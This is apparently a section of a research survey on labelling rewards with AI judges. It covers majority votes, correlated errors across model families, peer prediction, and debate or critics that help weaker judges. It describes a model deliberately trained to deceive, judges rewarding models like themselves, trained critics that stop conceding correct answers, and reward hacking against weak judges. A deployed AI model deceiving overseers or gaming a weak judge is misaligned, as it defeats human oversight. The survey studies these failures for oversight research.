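Most of these experiments score answers to questions, whereas a reward label is a verdict on someone else's answer, and this changes how well voting works. Suppose each of five copies solves an arithmetic problem with probability 0.4, and wrong answers are all different. The right answer then wins the vote whenever at least two copies find it, which happens 66% of the time. If the five instead judge whether a given solution is correct, and each is right with probability 0.4, all wrong verdicts are identical, so the majority is right only 32% of the time. Benchmarks with open-ended answers may therefore make the panel vote look like a stronger alternative to deliberation than it would be for labels. Consistent with this, Choi and colleagues found that voting raised Qwen's score on arithmetic from 81% to 99%, but on the two-way preference task only from 47.7% to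 48.7%.

A vote also discards everything the voters wrote except their conclusions. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) ran debates among three different models on six benchmarks and found that when they disagreed, the outvoted model was right about one time in four. It then trained a small classifier, which is not a language model, to decide from features of the debate logs when to overturn the majority. When the classifier did so, it was right 81.2% of the time. A language model given the same job overturned more wrong majorities, but also enough right ones to lower accuracy overall. The logs contained information that a classifier trained on known answers could use, but the language model judge, the kind RLAIF normally has to rely on, used it badly.

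The agents in most of these tests were also copies of one another, so no weak judge assessed the work of a stronger model. A panel vote is least likely to help when a weak judge does assess a stronger model, because voting does not remove a judge's bias. If a weak judge is right only 40% of the time on a certain kind of flawed answer, enlarging the panel from five to fifteen lowers its accuracy from 32% to 21%.

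## How far different models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model share its biases, so a larger panel of copies repeats them. Judges from different companies might correct one another because they were trained on partly different data. In Young's formula, a second model's value comes only from information the first lacks. That information is hard to measure, so it is easier to count the mistakes the models share. If two models nearly always go wrong on the same questions, the second can seldom correct the first.

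### Effective votes

Suppose each of $N$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The average of their errors then has variance $\sigma^2(1+(N-1)\rho)/N$. A panel of independent judges would have the same variance if its size were

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Liu and colleagues use the same expression in their analysis of copies. As the panel grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.39 even a thousand judges amount to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

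*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the three main benchmarks, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Every item had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli treated the most common label as the right answer.

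Kohli marked each judge's errors on 1,000 items from each benchmark, computed the correlation for each of the 36 pairs of judges, and put the average into the formula. On MNLI the average is 0.391, which gives $9/(1+8\times 0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated. The actual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method without that assumption gave 2.16. Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, as they often do in RLAIF.

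| Benchmark | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if judges erred independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority beats the best judge only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. But finding the best judge requires labelled data. The average judge is right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so a developer without labelled data gains an average of 4.5 points by using the majority vote instead of picking a judge at random.

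Adding more judges soon helps very little. Panels of five average 1.96 effective votes, and adding the other four judges raises that by only 0.22. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't help much either. The correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.46.

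Some of these shared errors may reflect disagreement among people about the right label rather than mistakes by the judges. All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were among the third of items that people disagreed about most. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it had the fewest on RewardBench, which has a fixed right answer for each pair.

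Effective votes describe how much averaging reduces error, but a reader who can tell which judge to believe could do better than averaging. At least one judge was right on 94.9% of the MNLI items, though nine random guessers would include the right label 97% of the time. Any method that selects one of the models' answers fails when all of them are wrong, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) works out the resulting limit for 67 models. The models were almost never all wrong on multiple-choice questions, but they sometimes were on open-ended mathematics and code, and on graduate-level science questions once the answer options were removed. Estimates from pairwise correlations understated how often all the models were wrong by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

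A reward label is often a choice between two verdicts. In that case, if two judges disagree, one of them is right, and their arguments might help a third party decide which. If both judges make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to argue about.

### Errors across companies and levels of ability

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on the Helm leaderboard. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have more options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm a shared company raised agreement by only 2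 percentage points, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model raised it by more than 5.

Random picking sets too low a baseline for agreement, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If models that err choose among three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, two models that both err will pick the same wrong option 54% of the time, even if they choose independently.

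Kim and colleagues' measure also leaves out questions that only one model gets wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20% of questions, but only 1% are missed by both, and on those they always give the same wrong answer. The measure would be 100%, even though each model is right on 95% of the questions the other misses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of shared wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong, which gives 2.6% here.

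Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy in a different way. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ how often independent models with the same accuracies would. Their similarity is then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they agree 75% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.28. The full version of $\kappa$ uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

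Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, it could account for up to a twentieth of the apparent errors for a model that scores 60%, and up to two fifths for a model that scores 95%. Every strong model will seem to make these same errors. Goel and colleagues limited this effect by using benchmarks on which even the best models made many errors.

A judge that shares the policy's mistakes will reward them. Kim and colleagues tested judges that mark an answer as correct when it matches their own, and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the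 questions and the smaller Qwen 41%. After controlling for accuracy, they found that similarity to the judge still correlated with higher marks, with correlations ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. This is a reason not to use the previous generation of a model to judge the next one.

Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, and the strong model improved more on tasks where the two differed more. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. They also looked at questions that the weak model got right but a strong model trained on the true labels got wrong. A strong model trained on the weak model's labels got 42% of these right. Some of those correct answers may come from ordinary variation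 between training runs, but the result suggests that a weaker model can hold information that a stronger one lacks.

### Accuracy matters more than family

The most recent study of shared errors doubts that choosing a second model for its difference is worth much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open models whether fixed claims were true, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, this happens at a rate of

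$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Replacing the second model with one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the shared errors to 8.2%. Replacing it with one that makes half as many errors, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 6.3%.

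Model family had an even smaller measured effect. Gorbett and colleagues read most of the models' verdicts with linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rates of shared errors were close, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the rate of shared errors was slightly higher across families. Disagreement between two models exposed only about two fifths of the better model's errors.

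They also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels, which would be useful in RLAIF. A model that answers "true" to both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" must be wrong about one of them, so two models that do this share an error. The method misses cases where both models answer "true" only to the false claim, and these are probably more dangerous.

A high correlation between models' errors does not always mean that they make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier work. By the formula for effective votes, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. But two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will also have identical errors on every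 toss, though neither has made a mistake.

### Pooling probabilities instead of votes

A vote discards how sure each judge is. Suppose two judges give a proof a 55% chance of being sound, and a third, which has noticed an apparent error, gives it 5%. A vote accepts the proof by two to one. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, instead multiply the judges' probabilities for each answer and rescale the results to sum to one:

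$$P(y\,|\,d_1,\dots,d_M) \propto \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(y\,|\,d_m)$$

Here $d_m$ is the private information of judge $m$. The product is 0.015 for "sound" and 0.192 for "faulty", so the pooled probability that the proof is faulty is 93%.

This rule is exact if all answers are equally likely beforehand and the judges' information is independent given the right answer. Shared errors break the second condition. If nine copies of a judge see the same evidence and each gives a proof a 70% chance of being correct, the combined estimate should stay at 70%, but the rule gives 99.95%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this overconfidence.

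They justify pooling with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. It sets essentially the same limit on votes and debates as the argument of Ao and colleagues, except that the agents' private information now includes each model's training data, which no judge can read. The same limit applies to the product, so the theorem doesn't rank the product above debate. Suppose the question is whether two documents have the same date, and each of two models has read a different one. Each model may assign equal probability to "yes" and "no", and the product will too, but the models can settle the question by telling each other the dates.

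Zhang and colleagues tested five different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, including the preference data that Choi and colleagues used. On average, the product was right 76.3% of the time and an ordinary majority vote 71.7%. A two-round debate in which each model read all the models' answers reached 74.2%, so debate beat the vote here, unlike in most tests with copies of one model. But a vote over five answers from each model reached 74.0%, nearly matching debate. On the preference data, the product scored 59.0% and the best debate 58.7%, a difference smaller than the typical variation between random seeds.

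Most of the product's advantage depends on a trained step that calibrates the probabilities. Calibration normally needs labelled examples, and RLAIF is most useful where labels are scarce.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction comes from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how rules create incentives. It pays a participant for a report that helps to predict other participants' reports, so nobody has to know the right answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer $A_t$, then estimates it again after reading another participant's answer $A_s$. The participant who wrote $A_s$ earns

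$$\log P(A_t\,|\,A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

The score is 0.92 if the expert's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and −0.69 if it falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The participants then rotate roles. They never read one another's answers, so this method is an alternative to deliberation.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. If those beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. The theorems cover a participant who lies alone, but not a group that colludes.

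To test the method in training, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers to make it deceptive. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on an ordinary judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In a separate test of whether scores could identify deceptive answers, ordinary judges did worse than chance against models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked against models more than 100 times the expert's size. Peer prediction takes roughly twice as much computing time per evaluation as an ordinary judge.

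The result is striking, but the conditions were favorable. Only one of the four participants, all copies of the same model, was told to deceive, so most of the answers to predict were honest. The researchers also fixed the training pairs in advance, so the policy could not search for answers that exploit the expert. When they applied the training to ordinary Llama, its accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the method corrected deliberate dishonesty but did little for honest mistakes.

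Shared mistakes are a particular problem for this method. If most participants hold the same misconception, repeating it makes their answers easier to predict, and a correct answer may receive a smaller reward. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed participant can help the expert guess where others will go wrong. But to do this, the participant's answer must make the common error predictable as well as avoid it.

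*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score with three small models from different families. The models answer in turn, each reading the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three mathematics benchmarks without any labels. The explanation for this gain is doubtful, because the published method trains each earlier model on its own answer and gives more weight to answers that do little to predict the reference. Training on an answer makes it more likely, so this should reinforce the outliers instead of correcting them. The comparison with ordinary training is also uneven, because the three models trained on the test questions (without the answers), while the models they were compared with trained on 500 problems from another dataset.

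### Attacking an answer instead of giving one

Nearly all these correlations come from models that separately answered the same questions or judged the same claims. A critic instead reads an existing answer and looks for faults. A model that tends to drop a minus sign when it solves an equation may still notice a missing one in a finished solution. So even two copies of the same model, which tend to fail on the same benchmark questions, could expose some of each other's errors.

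Gorbett and colleagues warn that models' errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output than when both judge a fixed claim. A plausible derivation could lead the judging model into a mistake it would not have made alone.

Feng and colleagues provide a little evidence on how models check answers, rather than how they write them. They had each of three models write several answers, then had all three choose among each writer's answers. For most writers, the model that chose best was one of the other two. This would happen two thirds of the time by chance, because two of the three choosers were other models. A better test would give a critic the kind of wrong answers it would have written itself, and count how often it finds a fault that the judge misses.

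## Whether a critic makes a weaker judge more accurate

In early experiments where debate helped a judge, the debaters had information the judge lacked. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about a passage that only the debaters could read, and judges made fewer errors with debate than with consultancy. A critic in that setup gives the judge information it has no other way to get. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and images, with judges that were weaker models but saw the same material as the debaters. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller there, and debate did not reliably beat a judge that answered the question alone. This setup is closer to RLAIF, where the judge can read everything the policy wrote. Later work on where debate stops helping includes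 *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

### Labelling code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues directly measured the accuracy of the reward label. A strong model solves a problem, a second instance of it says whether it agrees with the solution and why, and a weaker model rules the solution right or wrong. Neither strong model has to defend an answer it judges to be wrong. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution with no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and producing the exact output grid. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone. The judges solved fewer, and the gap was widest for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5% of the puzzles, while Gemini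 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%.

The measure is macro-F1, which gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones even when right ones are more common. For the right answers, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a+e}$$

where $a$ is the number of right answers that the judge accepts and $e$ is the total number of its mistakes. For the wrong answers, $a$ is the number that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two.

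In the larger Qwen pairing, the proposer solved about 737 of every 1,000 programming tasks correctly. Under consultancy, the judge accepted 702 of the correct solutions, but also 160 of the 263 wrong ones. F1 was 0.88 for correct solutions and 0.51 for wrong ones, and macro-F1 was just under 0.70. With a critic, the judge accepted 703 correct solutions and 87 wrong ones, and macro-F1 rose to 0.83.

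*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) adds three pairings on competition mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for four versions of what the judge reads.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
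| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
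| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and puzzles, full debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in the first three pairings. In the other two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points. Neither was statistically significant, though the test could have missed a true effect as large as three to five points.

In RLAIF, however, the judge normally reads the solution without the separate defence that consultancy adds, and Elasky and colleagues call the solution-only version the closest match to an ordinary reward model. The choice of baseline hardly matters on code and puzzles, but it does in mathematics, where the defence misled the judges badly enough to lower all three scores. There, debate appears to help the gpt-oss judge by 6 points compared with consultancy, but not at all compared with the solution alone. Only the larger Qwen pairing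 gains from a critic in mathematics when the baseline is the solution alone, and it gains 5 to 7 points instead of 15.

Rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing. In the three pairings that gained on code and puzzles, full debate and a single critique led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems. One solution, one critique and one verdict are therefore enough, at least when nobody trains a model on the result.

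### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Most of the improvement comes from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Across the three pairings, the share of all solutions that the judge wrongly accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when debate replaced consultancy, while the share it wrongly rejected barely changed. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong acceptances the more important error because they reinforce flawed reasoning in the policy, whereas wrong rejections only withhold a reward.

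A policy learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions, though. If acceptance gives a reward of 1 and rejection 0, right solutions in the larger Qwen pairing averaged 0.95 under consultancy and wrong ones 0.61, a difference of 0.34. With a critic, right solutions still averaged 0.95 but wrong ones averaged 0.33, so the difference rose to 0.62. The difference would shrink if a judge rejected more right solutions or accepted more wrong ones.

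One transcript shows the mechanism working. The task was to build a tree of $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below $n$. On its own, the judge traced the problem's examples, found that they worked, and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it for itself, worked through a small case that neither debater had tried, and found that the program built a tree with the wrong total.

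In a gpt-oss transcript, the same kind of objection failed. The proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero, and the critic named that input. The judge replied with a table showing a special rule for zero that the program did not contain, and gave its verdict with 99% confidence.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between their pairings by what they call a usable advantage. This requires the critic to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge to check the critic's claim instead of summarising it.

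The first part fits the data well. Their published error rates imply that the critic's own verdicts scored 12 to 20 macro-F1 points higher than the judge's in the three pairings where debate helped on code and puzzles. In the other two, the critic matched the judge or scored lower. The simpler explanation that debate helps when the debater is better at checking solutions than at producing them does not fit, because this was true in all five pairings.

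The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judge did so in at least 90% of cases with a critic. But a critic can also make a judge check less often. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in only 16% to 31% with one, and the Qwen3-4B judge showed a smaller drop. No person checked Claude Opus's labels, but labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one for gpt-oss.

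Both parts hold in the same three pairings and fail in the same two, so the experiment cannot show whether checking matters on its own. The later post gives a reason to doubt that it does. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping", which is hard to reconcile with the near-universal checking in the paper. Some of the drop must have another cause, because problems the critic gets wrong are likely harder for the judge too, but a judge that verified every claim should still have done better than 0.47.

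*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a compatible pattern for judges that argue with each other. When the very small Qwen3-1.7B discussed its verdicts with much stronger models, its measured accuracy rose by 29 to 32 percentage points, while pairs from the same family or of similar strength gained at most 5 points. These figures are only suggestive, because the software counted any unreadable initial verdict as a vote for the first option. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the small model learning to format its answer.

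Poor answer keys can reverse the result. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and colleagues on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the judge accepted 90% of failing solutions with debate and 30% without it. They traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. A later review, mostly by language models, flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. If a sound program fails a broken test, a judge that correctly accepts it is marked wrong. The researchers had good reason to change benchmarks, but they chose the current ones after seeing debate fail elsewhere.

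### Could one model have produced the same labels?

To check whether the gain came merely from extra computation, the researchers added a second consultant. Two instances each solved the problem and defended their own solutions, and the judge ruled on both. In the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 went from 69.5 with one consultant to 71.7 with two, a difference within the noise. In the smaller pairing, it fell from 69.4 to 63.8. Token volume does not explain the gain either. In the larger pairing, labels with one critique scored 15 points higher than labels with the proposer's defence, though they took about 31,000 tokens each rather than 38,000.

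This control shows that more one-sided argument is no substitute for a critic, but not how accurate the judge could have been if it had used the same tokens itself. The second consultant gave the judge another solution to assess and no more time to check the first. A fairer comparison would be with a judge that thinks for longer or checks the solution several times, and none of these runs included one.

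A change to the judge's prompt gives some hints about how that alternative would perform. The original instructions told the judge to trace an example for itself, distrust the proposer's defence and demand a concrete failing input. Removing them raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's solution-only score from 66.1 to 74.6 and left its score with a critique unchanged, so almost half of the critic's apparent contribution had come from a prompt that made the unaided judge less accurate. The gain from full debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Under the original prompt, the judge sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. In one case it overruled a proposer and critic that were both right, citing an error that the preceding line of the program made impossible. So a weak judge told to check harder may make more mistakes, and longer thinking could have the same effect. The gpt-oss judge,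 however, did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because the software could not read as many of its verdicts.

A stronger judge closed most of the gap. When Qwen3.5-122B was the judge, copies of one model filled all three roles, and the solution-only score rose to 80.1. A critique raised it to 84.7, a smaller but significant gain. Full debate beat consultancy by only 3.3 points, or by 1.9 with the simpler prompt, which was no longer significant.

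A copy's critique raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 points, but one call with the critic's prompt would have supplied a label at least as good. The critic had the same weights as the unaided judge and reached its own verdict after reading the same problem and solution. By the published error rates, that verdict scores about 86, slightly more than the judge that read the critique. The critic's prompt apparently got more out of the model than the judge's prompt did, so the gain doesn't show that deliberation between copies adds information a single call can't supply.

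The same arithmetic applies to the weaker judges. In all three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading a critique was within 3 points of the critic's own. The weak judge is the trusted party, and it is useful only when it rejects the critic's false claims. These critics made few false claims. They objected to a correct solution in 1% to 2% of puzzles and 3% to 11% of programming tasks, and nobody had rewarded them for winning. The judge's recall of 0.47 when the critic is wrong suggests that it would protect poorly against a critic trained to persuade it.

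### The objection that this is not debate

In reply to the post, a researcher with experience of earlier debate experiments wrote that a critic free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra prompting steps. Debate in scalable oversight is meant to make dishonesty a losing strategy, which requires opponents. The commenter argued that without opponents, the experiment only compares ways of arranging prompts.

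Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They plan to train models on both the adversarial game and a cooperative one, in which the proposer and critic earn or lose reward when they disagree, get nothing when they agree on a right answer, and both lose reward when they agree on a wrong one. The objection matters little for label accuracy, since any improvement from scaffolding still counts, but it matters a great deal for how the critic will behave once training rewards it, which these experiments do not test.

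The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favours debate. Suppose half of the solutions are right and two judges guess at random. A judge that accepts half of the solutions has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% scores 0.40, though both are right half the time. Judges accept more solutions under consultancy than under debate, so some of debate's lead might only reflect a more even split between accepting and rejecting.

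The researchers replied that accuracy has the opposite fault, because it can favor a judge that rejects nothing. The proposers were right more often than not, so a judge that always agreed with the Opus proposer would be 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38. The researchers then calculated that, in the larger Qwen pairing on code, random judges with the same acceptance rates as theirs would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. Differences in acceptance rate therefore account for about 1 point of debate's 14-point lead. They also compared the two methods by Youden's J, the share of right solutions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted, which is zero for any random judge. In RLAIF with a reward of 1 or 0, J equals the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers, so it is arguably the measure they should have used from the start. Debate's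 lead in J was significant in five pairings, three on code and puzzles and two on mathematics. The accuracy gains on code and puzzles were 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 percentage points.

Another commenter noted that every critic came from the same model family as its judge and so might miss the same errors. The researchers thought this likely and promised to test critics from other families.

### Competing and cooperating critics

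If a critic need not oppose the proposer, opposition might even do harm. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for two different models to decide whether a GPT-4 response contains a mistake. In the competitive version, the models argue for opposite verdicts. In the consensus version, they revise their verdicts until they agree. In the cooperative version, they are prompted to supply evidence the other missed, concede its correct points and state their confidence, and a program checks that their quotations are exact. When there is a judge, it is another instance of the first model in the pair.

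The researchers scored the verdicts by F2, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to finding every mistake than to avoiding false alarms. These are averages over ten runs:

| Models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
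| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competition was worse than a single model every time, often by a wide margin. The competing models misread the task requirements in their own favour and stated weak claims with great confidence. They also had to argue every case, even when they began with the same verdict. Skipping those debates helped, but competition still scored below cooperation for every pair of models. Consensus failed because the stronger model tended to abandon a correct verdict to agree with the weaker one.

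Cooperation beat the better single model by 2 to 3 points in three pairings and lost to it by 1.5 in the fourth. At about 14,700 tokens per response, it also outscored a vote over 14 answers from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama, which most forms of discussion do not. Voting over both models' answers levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. This is some of the better evidence that an exchange can add something at equal compute, though the margin is small and depends on the two models making different errors.

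The margin is harder to interpret because F2 penalizes false alarms only lightly. If 60% of responses contained a mistake, a judge that flagged every response would have an F2 score of 88 but would be useless as a source of reward. In a single run, the first pairing's cooperative F1 score was 76.3, compared with 74.9 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that cooperation is at least as good as competition. They point out that competing debaters may settle into an equilibrium in which their messages carry no information, so the judge learns to ignore them. That can happen, but the comparison is uneven because the proof evaluates competition at its worst equilibrium and cooperation at its best. It also assumes that each cooperating model wants to be informative about the truth, whereas the models in the experiment are only prompted to be. Training could not enforce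 this assumption in RLAIF, which has no known answers to use in rewarding informativeness.

The cooperative protocol of Jiang and colleagues depends on honest models too. They prove that when the two strong models usually end up agreeing, accuracy depends mainly on those models and hardly at all on the judge.

### Judges outside mathematics and code

A judge can partly check an answer about a program or puzzle by working through a case. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead tested claims that most readers could not check, about little-known developments in science and technology such as supersonic aircraft policy. One instance of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in turns of up to 100 words. The judge chose between the statements before and after reading the arguments.

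Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The gain is barely statistically significant and the drop just misses significance. With more than 40 experiments on AI judges, a few changes of that size would turn up by chance. Neither judge had much room to improve, since both could already answer most of the questions correctly.

People did better. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. However, the debate group started below chance and finished less than 8 points above it. The groups ended about 9 points apart, which could be random variation if each had fewer than 100 people, as the percentages suggest.

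Carro and colleagues also let AI judges discuss the debate with one another before ruling. None of the group procedures made them significantly more accurate, however many judges took part. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the judges who were right reported more confidence. In panels of different models, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

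## A training run with and without an opponent

A critic that improves a judge's labels on a fixed set of answers may stop helping once a policy trains against those labels, especially if the critic is also rewarded for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the same policy against the same weak judge, with and without a critic. This is the most direct test so far of whether deliberation adds to the surviving signal. The runs with a critic did better, but the runs also differed in other ways, so it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the critic.

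### How the runs worked

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never changed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Half were used for training and half for validation. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the policy it supervised.

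In the baseline, the proposer reasons privately and then writes a solution, and the judge reads only the solution. In debate, another instance of the policy reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique for the judge. In both setups, the proposer's reward is $r$, its share of the judge's eight votes. The critic's reward in debate is $1-r$.

The proposer and critic share one set of weights, which is trained in both roles. In about half of each batch, the policy writes several solutions to the same problem. In the other half, it writes several critiques of the same solution. Critiques are limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and longer ones are penalized.

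The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Another prompt, which told the critic to give the strongest evidence against every solution, led to the same behavior, so the reward evidently influenced the critic more than the instructions did.

### Peak accuracy and what followed

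| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed this share of the gap between the baseline and verifiable reward:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

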